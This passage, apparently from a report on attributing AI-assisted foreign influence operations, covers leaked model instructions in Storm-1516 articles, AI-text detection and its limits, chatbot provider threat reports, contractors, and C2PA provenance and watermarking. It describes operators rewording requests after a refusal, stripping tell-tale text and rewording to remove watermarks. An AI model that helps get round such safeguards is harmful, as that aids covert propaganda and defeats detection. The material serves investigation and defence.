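AI also creates a new kind of evidence when operators publish its text without reading it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that the French agency VIGINUM and Recorded Future had already linked to Storm-1516. For comparison, they collected 2,385 articles by human journalists from the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. They then used a language model to search the Storm-1516 articles for leftover instructions or comments from the model that had written them.

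They found such leaks on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles, or about 9% of the total:

- In 115 articles, the model commented on its own work, for example by noting that the original article did not mention Macron.
- In 81, mostly on one website, it claimed an identity, such as an expert with more than 30 years of experience.
- In 42, English words appeared in the French text.

The English words are the weakest evidence. One of the researchers' examples, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, is also standard text in a WordPress subscription form. Nobody checked the language model's findings against a sample labelled by people, so the counts are approximate.

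The most revealing leak is a ten-point checklist at the end of one article, listing how the model had followed each instruction. According to the checklist, the model had rewritten the article in French, removed references to other media, condemned Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and included "positive framing" of Putin. The original article was about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and a supposed global conspiracy, so the political message came from the instructions, not the subject.

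Such a list is better evidence that someone directed the content than a biased article is, because it shows that somebody asked for the bias. It does not identify that person, since a private supporter of Russia could write the same ten instructions, and a rival could plant them to make a site look Russian.

Other features of the articles fit the checklist. Only 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspapers, as one would expect if the model had been instructed not to mention other media. After the researchers removed exact duplicates, nearly 10% of the articles still shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. But the two collections differ in purpose and sources as well as authorship, and human propagandists also quote selectively and reuse their work.

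This evidence may not last, because an operator could remove most leaks with a simple search for phrases such as "the original article", or by having a second model check each text. The absence of a leak is weak evidence that a person wrote the article.

### Identifying the model

Software for detecting AI-written text usually either learns from examples of human and AI writing or measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Icard and colleagues note that detectors trained on examples often do badly on new models, subjects and languages, and that predictability scores depend on which model is used to calculate them. Short posts are particularly difficult to classify. Watermarks avoid some of these problems, but only if the model's operator has left them switched on.

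Detection can work well under favourable conditions. Given one simulated post and one real one, a classifier in *TeleTwin* told them apart 96% of the time. It had examples from the model that wrote the simulated posts, and nobody had edited those posts. Even real posts from an earlier period could be told from later ones 66% of the time, because the news had changed.

Icard and colleagues tried to go further and identify which model Storm-1516 had used. They relied on a method called RAIDAR, which asks a model to rewrite a text and measures how much it changes. The idea is that models change AI-written text less than human text, because it already follows the patterns they prefer. The similarity score is:

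score = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer text)

If turning a 1,000-character article into its rewritten version takes 300 edits, the score is 0.7. A higher score means the model changed less of the article.

Recorded Future had already concluded that CopyCop was running versions of Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on its own servers. Icard and colleagues therefore tested three Llama 3 models and four others on both collections:

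| Model | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|
| Three Llama 3 models | Storm-1516's |
| Mistral | Storm-1516's, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr, a model built on Mistral | Storm-1516's |
| Qwen | No significant difference |
| Gemma | The newspapers' |

The result is consistent with Recorded Future's conclusion but does not point specifically to Llama. Based on this test alone, Mistral would be the most likely source. The difference between the two collections also accounted for only about 2% of the variation between texts, so the method could reveal little about a single article. Part of that difference may come from the newspapers' many quotations rather than from who wrote the text.

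Recorded Future's evidence from the servers is more useful for identifying who was responsible. In March 2025, a subdomain of a site tied to Dougan displayed the login page of a program for chatting with language models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook* also cites reporting that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, helped to pay for the network's AI servers. If that reporting is correct, AI replaced the money trail left by writers' wages with one left by payments for servers.

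### Why AI-written text does not identify a sponsor

Suppose an operation uses AI for 95% of its posts and ordinary people use it for 30% of theirs. A post from the operation is then only about three times as likely to be AI-written as a post from an ordinary person (95 divided by 30). If other evidence puts the chance that an account belongs to the operation at 10%, learning that a post from the account was AI-written would raise that chance to 26%.

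An imperfect detector weakens the finding. If it catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.8. Wider use of AI weakens it more, because once ordinary people use AI for 60% of their posts, even a perfect detector gives a ratio of only 1.6. Checking ten posts from the same account adds less evidence than it seems to, because someone who uses AI for one post probably uses it for the others.

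With these figures, a finding that a person wrote the post would be stronger evidence, since it is 14 times as likely for an ordinary user (70 divided by 5). But it would only help rule out an operation that relies on AI. Tenet's commentators spoke in their own words and would have passed the test easily.

All this concerns whether an account belongs to an operation. Identifying who runs the operation takes other evidence. If Russian, Chinese and commercial operators all use AI for 95% of their posts, finding AI-written text doesn't help an investigator tell which of them is responsible.

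Knowing which model wrote the text rarely helps identify the sponsor either. Anyone can download Llama 3, and *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russia uses Chinese AI to spread lies about the war. An investigator who assumed that the sponsor and the model came from the same country would have blamed the United States for CopyCop, which used Llama 3, and China for the operations against Ukraine.

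DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) repeats the public attribution of Storm-1516 to the GRU, but the style of the articles could not have established that attribution. Icard and colleagues studied texts that others had already attributed. Their work shows how the articles were probably made, and it could help link a newly found site to the same production line if that site used the same unusual instructions.

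### Personas that never waver

An account that is too consistent may also belong to an invented person. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four language models reply to 180 online discussions as eight political characters, and used one of the four to score how strongly each reply expressed the character's ideology. For a typical character, the scores varied by only about 6% of the average. Olejnik suggests looking more closely at an account if its views and rhetoric hardly change across very different conversations.

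Unusual consistency could plausibly reveal an AI persona, but this is untested on real accounts. The study did not measure how much people vary, and many political commentators say much the same thing whatever the subject. A single-issue activist might be more consistent than an AI persona. The study's AI characters also differed considerably in stability, and the least stable varied by 23%. An operator who learned of the method could instruct the model to express occasional doubts or change its tone.

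A sudden change in an account's behaviour may be more useful evidence than unusual stability. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes looking for such changes, partly because coordinated accounts have learned to vary their timing and imitate the language of genuine communities. This approach suits a common shortcut found by Two Six Technologies, in which operators reuse old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones. An account that switches overnight from one country's politics to another's has probably changed hands or clients, although people also sell accounts for ordinary commercial reasons.

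### AI-made pundits and cheap content

Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, reviewed nine campaigns that used AI (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025, *Cheap Tricks*). It found that AI had made the campaigns faster and larger, but that much of their content was still poor, with stiff video presenters, broken text and bad grammar.

A network called Falsos Amigos, very likely based in China, made some mistakes that helped investigators. It published AI summaries of articles from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, and some of its thumbnail images still carried CGTN's logo. The source code of one of its websites contained the prompt someone had given an image generator to make the site's logo. The thumbnails are good evidence of where the articles came from, but weaker evidence of who ran the network, because anyone can copy a broadcaster's articles.

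Another kind of mistake, promoting conflicting causes, suggested that a contractor was running some accounts. These accounts, which resembled those in Sneer Review, an operation OpenAI had exposed, argued both for and against China and also supported Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. They ran the campaigns every week, sometimes with the same comments. No government would want all of these messages, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think a company was probably working for several clients. Such companies may become more common. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the firm Alethea said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

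*Cheap Tricks* can only describe campaigns that somebody noticed. A persona that fooled everyone would not be in the sample, so the report is better evidence that bad AI content is common than that good AI content is rare.

Between May and June 2026, Graphika's next study of the subject, *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), found more than 150 accounts and channels that used a recurring set of invented experts to comment on world affairs. One of these experts appeared on 154 channels. More than 140 other YouTube channels carried deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, including the American television host Rachel Maddow. The study documented this activity without finding a sponsor.

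The channels repeatedly criticised the West and praised China, although much of their commentary was factual and unbiased. They used the same personas and video templates and promoted the same videos. Sadek and Turner thought the channels probably shared tools for making content, but could not confirm that they belonged to one network or identify who ran them.

At least some of the channels may exist to make money from views. The most common persona also gave advice on gold and silver, which makes more sense as a way to attract viewers than as Chinese propaganda. Dramatic videos about America's decline may also get more clicks. Several unrelated people who bought the same video template or copied a successful persona would produce much of the same pattern as a single operator.

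### Can personas replace paid commentators?

States have strong reasons to replace paid commentators with AI personas, which cost less and are easier to keep secret. A persona needs no contract, can write in any language and cannot identify the client to the police. Quality need not suffer much either. *Generative propaganda* studied a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI and found that it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

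Researchers showed those readers the articles, and reaching people outside a study is harder. Of CopyCop's 35 American sites, only six had carried the network's original stories or received a mention on social media by September 2025. The others republished rewritten news. On X, Two Six Technologies found that a typical fake account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year received 17 to 22 reactions per post, but they had tens of thousands of followers and wrote most of their own material.

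CopyCop's AI articles have few readers, but they make a new website look like a working newspaper until the network needs it for a fabricated story. Real influencers then spread the story, and Recorded Future credits them with much of the network's reach. The staged video about Haitian voters also spread this way, through an influencer's $100 post.

Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels with AI voices, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubt that many real people watched, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. But many people watch videos without commenting, so the size of the real audience is uncertain.

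A network that targeted Canadians in 2026 poses the most serious challenge to behavioural evidence. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, added AI voices and redrew the influencers' lips. The false influencers commented on the trade war between Canada and the United States, often from AI-written scripts. In about three months, the accounts posted 3,201 videos and received 22.1 million views.

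By comparison, Tenet's videos had about 16 million views on YouTube over roughly ten months, after RT had allegedly spent nearly $10 million. Average views per video were close, at about 6,900 for the Canadian network and 8,000 for Tenet. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube count views differently, and a short clip takes less time to watch than a half-hour Tim Pool video. Still, these figures are good evidence that AI personas can reach a large audience.

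Real people still have a clear advantage when a sponsor needs a particular story to spread quickly. Even by the lower count, the Haitian video got more than 70 times as many views from a single post as the average video in the Canadian network. That comparison favours real people, because reporters investigated the video after it had spread widely, and most paid posts probably do much worse. View counts also do not measure whether anybody changed their mind. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

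The Canadian network used real people's faces without permission, which may have made viewers trust it more. This also gave investigators evidence that an invented pundit would not, because the real people can say they never recorded the videos, and their original clips can show what the operator changed. Bridgman and colleagues conclude that the network was almost certainly run from outside North America, but this does not identify the sponsor.

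## What AI companies' own records reveal, and where they stop

If the operators behind the false Canadian influencers wrote their scripts with a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may still hold their prompts, uploaded files and account data. These records sometimes include the client's name, which operators take care to keep out of the posts.

### What operators tell a chatbot

Operators describe their work to a chatbot because this context makes its answers more useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the users of three Iranian accounts, who relied on VPNs and foreign phone numbers because the company blocks access from Iran. But they repeatedly told the company's model, Claude, their locations, institutions and roles.

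Some operators also use chatbots for office work. A Russian speaker running a radio operation in the Central African Republic had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", then asked it which employees to fire. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user in Pakistan who wanted help carrying out someone else's instructions, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports.

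Prompts can expose a campaign before any of it is published. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". From these reports, OpenAI learned that the police had apparently gone ahead with the operation without ChatGPT, and that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

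These are the same kinds of documents that leaked from the Social Design Agency, and they may contain just as much boasting. But they are harder to forge than leaked documents, because the AI company knows which account uploaded each file and when.

Users also lie to chatbots, often to get around a refusal. When Claude refused requests from the operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, the operator suggested more innocent wording and continued. The most trustworthy details are therefore those a user had no reason to invent, such as an institution's name in a document's footer.

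| Record | What it can support | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompts | The operator's native language | An emigrant or a private client who speaks it |
| Login addresses and working hours | The operator's location | A VPN, or staff hired abroad |
| Uploaded reports and plans | The employer, the client and the task | Boasting, or a sales pitch |
| Files of standing instructions | What the message is and who it is for | A template copied from someone else |
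| Text and images from the model | Which public posts the user helped to make | The user supplied a client who did the posting |

The campaign that employed the user in Pakistan shows that the language of the prompts can be misleading. Its users ran Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets, and nearly all the content concerned Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to any government, although an investigator might reasonably have suspected the Russian state because most of the other users wrote in Russian.

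### Matching private drafts to public posts

An investigation may start with an AI company's detection systems or with a tip. Staff read the suspicious account's prompts, search the internet for text the model produced, and examine whoever posted it. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had produced.

A long exact match between text in a chatbot conversation and a published article is almost never a coincidence, but the user might have pasted the text from a public page. The company's logs can rule this out if they show that the conversation took place before publication. In the Rudnev campaign, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared under a journalist's name the next day. The user must have written the article or obtained it from somebody who had it before publication.

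Attempts to disguise AI writing can make a match between a published article and a company's records more convincing. A Ghanaian website published an article with a sentence in which two phrases ran together. Readers would have seen only a typing error, but OpenAI had the original, which had a dash between the phrases. Somebody had apparently removed the dashes because people associate them with AI.

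Matches can also connect accounts that seem unrelated. Rybar, the pro-Russian channel that ranked last in a test for coordinated behaviour, had links to a group of ChatGPT users who also wrote for other accounts on X and Telegram. Those accounts had no declared connection to Rybar and appeared to be in different parts of the world. One user asked for help, on Rybar's behalf, with commercial plans for covert interference campaigns in Africa.

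Still, a match proves only that the user helped make a post. The user may not control the account that published it, and the match doesn't show who paid.

OpenAI tends to give a likelihood, such as "very likely", while Anthropic sometimes states "high confidence", which describes the quality of the evidence. When OpenAI judges that accounts "very likely originated in Russia", that likelihood applies to where the users were, and they could have been there without working for the Russian state.

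### How far up the chain the records lead

| Case | Who ran it | Whom it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Three Iranian operations | People working in or for state propaganda institutions | The Iranian state |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A single user | Senior officials of the United Arab Emirates, according to the user's file |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a private Chinese technology company | Provincial governments, unnamed |
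| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Unconfirmed clients |
| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Unconfirmed clients |
| International Burke Institute | Users very likely in Russia, perhaps with people in Israel | Not established |

The Iranian attributions are the strongest of these because they combine the users' own statements, official branding on their documents and public information about the people involved. Anthropic linked users to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office, and the Bina Cultural Observatory, where it traced one account to a director-level official.

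An impostor could claim to work for the first of these, but probably wouldn't need ministerial planning papers, including arrangements for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. The state almost certainly paid for the work too, since propaganda is these institutions' official business. Anthropic's phrase "within or on behalf of" means that some users may not have been staff.

The case against the UAE depends more heavily on one document. A single user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" and gave Claude the same instruction file in hundreds of sessions. The file set out a plan to dismantle the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

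A list of recipients is weaker evidence than an order, because a consultant hoping for a government contract might address a proposal to the same people. But this user also funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Few consultants would do so much merely in the hope of a contract. The file makes it likely that officials knew of the work, though it is less clear how closely they directed it.

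The user also wrote testimony for two real, named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. In its overview, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live" session, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. Even if both people spoke, a draft in someone else's chatbot account is not evidence that they knew who had commissioned it.

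In the Central African case, outside evidence helped Anthropic trace the user's activity to the Russian state. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic and independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. The project had already reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the radio station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which the company believes Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023.

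Sometimes the records suggest the type of client but don't identify the client. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who prompted in Chinese and posed as Americans on social media, where they complained that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" and judged that the users likely belonged to a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments in China.

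The users had asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports about building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection on Facebook. These reports are good evidence of a professional operation, but OpenAI names neither the company nor a province. A firm with several government customers may also have private ones, so even a signed contract with one province would not prove that the province had ordered the posts about data centres.

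The same team tried to influence a real commentator without paying anyone. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, they had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's "dark side". If this had worked, the resulting criticism would have been sincere and left no bank record, though the YouTuber would have had the messages, sent under false names.

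### Why the trail often ends at a contractor

The records of LKM's operation were detailed, but Anthropic could not confirm any of the French agency's clients. The agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, under the names of invented journalists. Matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The sites looked independent, but they shared a hosting deployment that led investigators to one Claude account.

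The articles' political slant varied by audience, so they were poor evidence of who the clients were. Sometimes the system rewrote the same news story with opposite slants. Anthropic thinks the agency supported whoever was paying at the time.

Anthropic's best clue to who was behind the network concerned the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. The network's articles on Congo usually backed the Congolese government, but there were only 318 of them, less than 4% of the total. Stronger evidence is that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo. This would fit a client with a stake in the conflict, which could be a government, a mining company or a private supporter. Anthropic found no evidence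 that any government directed the work.

Contractors block attribution because their clients may never use the AI themselves. A client can explain what it wants in a meeting and pay by bank transfer, so the AI company has only the contractor's prompts. To identify the client, an investigator needs the contractor's contracts and bank records. A French court might be able to obtain LKM's, but Anthropic has no power to do so.

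The Rudnev campaign was an exception because people at different levels of it used ChatGPT. The user in Pakistan asked for help with instructions, and a Russian-speaking user had the model translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the Pakistani user. OpenAI could therefore see instructions being prepared as well as carried out. If the Russian speakers had used another company's model, OpenAI would have seen only the contractor's side.

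In Malaysia, the beneficiary of the work was easier to identify than the client. BBS sold access to a platform that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. This doesn't prove that he or his party hired anyone, because a company might inflate a politician's figures to impress him or to demonstrate its product. The operators sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

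The platform's fake news site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing the outlets' names. These articles may just have been free material to fill the site, since the operators also rewrote ordinary Malaysian news. But removing the names looks like covert foreign propaganda, so someone who saw only the site might have suspected a different country.

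Unrelated commercial work is often the clearest sign of a contractor. The operator of "Stop News", a set of fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain, also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) concludes that this mix of work is consistent with a marketing company that runs influence operations for hire. The advertisements do not make state involvement less likely, because a company working for a state can also have other clients.

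A shared contractor can help connect two operations, but like a shared server, it is weak evidence on its own. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists a shared contractor among the links between Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, which the US Justice Department had already connected to Doppelganger.

### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. Its main product is a "sovereignty index" of nearly 200 countries, which puts the United States first and Russia fourth (Šlerka, 2026, *International Burke Institute*). On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts that promoted the institute and very likely came from Russia.

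OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and asked ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They produced posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and called for better relations with Russia. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity.

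OpenAI had less evidence about the institute's own website because OpenAI's models had not written the articles there. OpenAI staff checked a sample of 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another referred to Germany's "traffic-light coalition" as the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

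After OpenAI shared its information, Meta investigated and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. It found links to people in Russia. It also found AI-made videos of invented analysts and fabricated papers on genuine academic websites. The network had spent about $6,400 on ads, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales, and had about 200 followers on each platform. That is at least $16 per follower, although the ads presumably reached non-followers too.

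Meta's finding is useful support because the company has its own account and payment records. But OpenAI had told Meta what to look for, so the finding was not completely independent. Neither company published the login data behind its conclusion.

The institute rejected the allegations the next day in a statement about Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's report. It argued that other people's use of its publications or name is not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). This is right in principle, because Russian operatives could promote a foreign think tank that has never heard of them, just as Doppelganger's operators planned to reprint Ukrainian commentators without their consent.

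But the argument does not explain the posts on the institute's own accounts. The institute's Substack account posted replies that the Russian-speaking users had written. Unless that account was an imitation, whoever ran it was working with these users or was one of them.

Outsiders can check other parts of the institute's defence more easily. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute claimed to publish original research and to give "full source attribution" for other people's work. But after OpenAI's report, somebody replaced the food scientist's name on the migration article with the name of one of its real authors. Radim Polčák, a Czech professor on the list of experts, told Šlerka that he had nothing to do with the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez found another academic who had not agreed to be listed, and noted that two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed.

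Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, adds that at least three current or former experts at her own think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, were on the list and had never heard of the institute. The institute's unsigned reply also did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership.

All this is strong evidence that the institute is deceptive, but not that it is Russian. A private fraudster who wanted to look important might also copy articles and borrow famous names. The case for a Russian connection depends mainly on account data that only OpenAI and Meta hold, with some support from the "Svetofor" mistake.

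Neither company names a Russian state body as the sponsor. Šlerka points to leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency was planning influence operations in 2024, but those plans do not by themselves connect the agency to this institute. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. They may have been partners, employees or dupes of the users in Russia, but OpenAI could not determine which.

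There is therefore good reason to be highly confident that people in Russia secretly promoted the institute, and somewhat less confident that they controlled it. The public evidence justifies at most low confidence about which organisation, if any, paid them.

### Where the records stop

An operator can avoid leaving provider records by running a model on its own machines. Any logs are on the operator's servers, so investigators would have to seize or steal them. CopyCop ran Llama 3 this way, and the Chinese police's "cyber special operations" also relied on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI could not say why the people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" had used an American chatbot instead.

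The published cases therefore show little about careful operators. Refusals may push operators towards models that leave no records, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister suggests. OpenAI's refusal was still reasonable, but it meant that the company saw the plan and the later status reports without seeing the posts being written.

Operators who use several commercial models leave part of the evidence with each company. Stop News wrote scripts with ChatGPT, then used other services to make videos with an AI newsreader. OpenAI could not identify those services. The companies running them may each have had the operator's account details without knowing that the newsreader was part of a Russian campaign.

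Once text leaves the chatbot, an AI company also cannot see who read a post, whether an influencer was paid to share it, or whether anybody sent an email that the model drafted. Operators' own figures are a poor substitute. Anthropic saw dashboards for the Malaysian platform that recorded millions of views for one official's account, but it could not verify those figures.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they know. Information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute's accounts, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian operation in Africa. A tip from OpenAI also helped Anthropic find a Kenyan marketer who was producing political tweets in batches of 50. An AI company can see drafts and instructions that never reach Facebook, but it can't see the advertising payments and account administrators that Meta can.

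### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify much of what a company publishes about the visible side of an operation. The African operation placed articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. In searches that anyone can repeat, OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but not in Norway's national research database or the university library's catalogue, and matched his photograph to an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

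Outside researchers sometimes correct an AI company's assessment. In 2024, OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two.

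People outside the company cannot correct a misreading of the prompts in the same way. A company may quote one sentence from hundreds of conversations, and readers have to trust that the rest does not change its meaning. They also have to trust the company's choice of cases. Anthropic states that its report covers the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so the report is a poor basis for estimating how many operations are Russian or how many work for a state.

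A company's account is hardest to trust when the company is a party to the dispute. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers a campaign against data centres, which AI companies need, and another that criticised American technology policy and tariffs. It also links the second campaign to X accounts whose owners claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI, the company accused, describes those claims as "entirely false".

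The evidence for that link is also weaker than a text match, because none of the accounts complaining about ChatGPT appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They repeatedly interacted with accounts from the tariff campaign, and both groups once quoted the same post within a few hours. They were all created in late 2025 and had few followers or none. These details make coordination likely but don't show who was in charge. OpenAI found police terminology in the prompts of the users behind the tariff campaign but could not establish which institution they worked for.

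A company in this position could make honest critics look like foreign agents. Some of the posts about data centres linked to legitimate news about electricity prices, and OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts, so someone who opposes a data centre in their town is very unlikely to have got the idea from China.

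### The case for regular disclosure

Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do. She thinks regular reports would create a public record of foreign influence, give journalists and academics leads, and help other companies act.

AI companies have published their reports at irregular intervals. Anthropic published in March, August and November 2025, then waited ten months before its next large report. Meta issued an adversarial threat report for every quarter of 2022, but its schedule has since changed. The report it labelled as covering the second half of 2026 came out that August and mostly describes the first half.

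Regular reports would be more useful if they also followed a common format. Similar labels can mean different things. Anthropic rated the UAE operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it ran across several platforms, but rated an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group Category Two, although it also used several. The difference may be justified, since the scale also depends on how many communities the content reached, but Anthropic's stated reasons do not make clear whether it is.

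A better format would give separate confidence levels for where the users were, who employed them and which state, if any, was the client. It would also distinguish text matches, statements by the user and inferences from behaviour. Companies could disclose how many cases they left out and whether they were targets themselves.

More detailed reports would also help operators learn from their mistakes. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM's finding that Stop News drastically reduced its use of AI images after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. The bans may have contributed to the change, but an operator who reads that a document footer exposed a ministry will probably delete the footer next time. Companies could reduce this risk by letting a few independent researchers examine the full prompts confidentially and publish their own confidence levels without the identifying details.

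## Provenance standards and sponsorship labels

An investigator who wants an AI company's records first has to know which company to ask. The video file sometimes identifies the company, because camera makers and AI companies increasingly add provenance data (a signed record or a watermark) to the files their products create. To learn who paid for a video, however, viewers need a sponsorship label, and they depend on someone to add it honestly.

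### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its members include Sony, Nikon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. A camera, editing program or AI service creates the record in five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. One might record that an AI model generated the video, and another that somebody cropped it.
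2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. imgkey's *C2PA overview* calls this a hard binding between the record and the file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions, including the one that holds the content's own hash, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
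5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and usually stores this inside the file.

imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure* gives an example from Photoshop, in which the claim contains the program's version number, the time, and separate hashes for the editing history and the image. If someone deleted an embarrassing edit from the history, its hash would no longer match the one in the claim. If they corrected the claim to match, the signature would fail.

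The record is a summary because C2PA recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when a file is created or exported from an editing program.

Anyone can generate a key, so trust in a signature depends on who signed it. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software checks the signer's certificate against a list of approved issuers. The signer is usually the company that made the camera or software, not the person who used it.

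| Result of the check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Almost nothing | The file may never have had one, or somebody may have removed it |
| Hash or signature does not match | The file or record changed after signing | The cause may be fraud or ordinary software |
| Valid record, unknown signer | The file has not changed since somebody signed it | The signer could be anyone |
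| Valid record, trusted signer | A known product made the record, and the file has not changed since | The scene may be staged, or the speaker paid |

A trusted provenance record can still mislead. If someone uses a camera that signs its recordings to film a screen playing an AI-made video, the record will correctly show that the camera made the recording, but not that the video on the screen was fake.

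### Watermarks

A screenshot does not keep the manifest, and many programs remove it when they convert or compress files. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes small changes throughout an image or audio track that people do not notice but a detector can find. The pattern can survive moderate cropping and compression, although heavy editing may destroy it.

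A watermark usually carries much less information than a manifest. A positive SynthID result indicates that a tool using SynthID made or altered the content, but does not provide an editing history. A negative result does not rule out other AI tools. C2PA also allows a watermark to serve as a "soft binding" that helps software find a manifest after someone has removed it from the file.

A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A scheme simpler than SynthID's shows the principle. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Writers who do not know the key use the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model uses it 65% of the time.

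In a 400-word article, the model would use about 260 favoured words, compared with about 200 for a person. The standard deviation for ordinary text is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the model's count is six standard deviations above the average for ordinary text, which is very strong evidence that the model wrote the article. A 25-word post by the model would contain about 16 favoured words, but about one in nine ordinary posts of that length would contain 16 or more. Short posts are therefore nearly as difficult for this method as for detectors that work without a watermark.

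An operator can also remove a text watermark by having a second model reword the article. CopyCop, a pro-Russian network, did not need to do this because it ran Llama 3 on its own servers, where nobody could force it to turn a watermark on.

### What platforms keep and show

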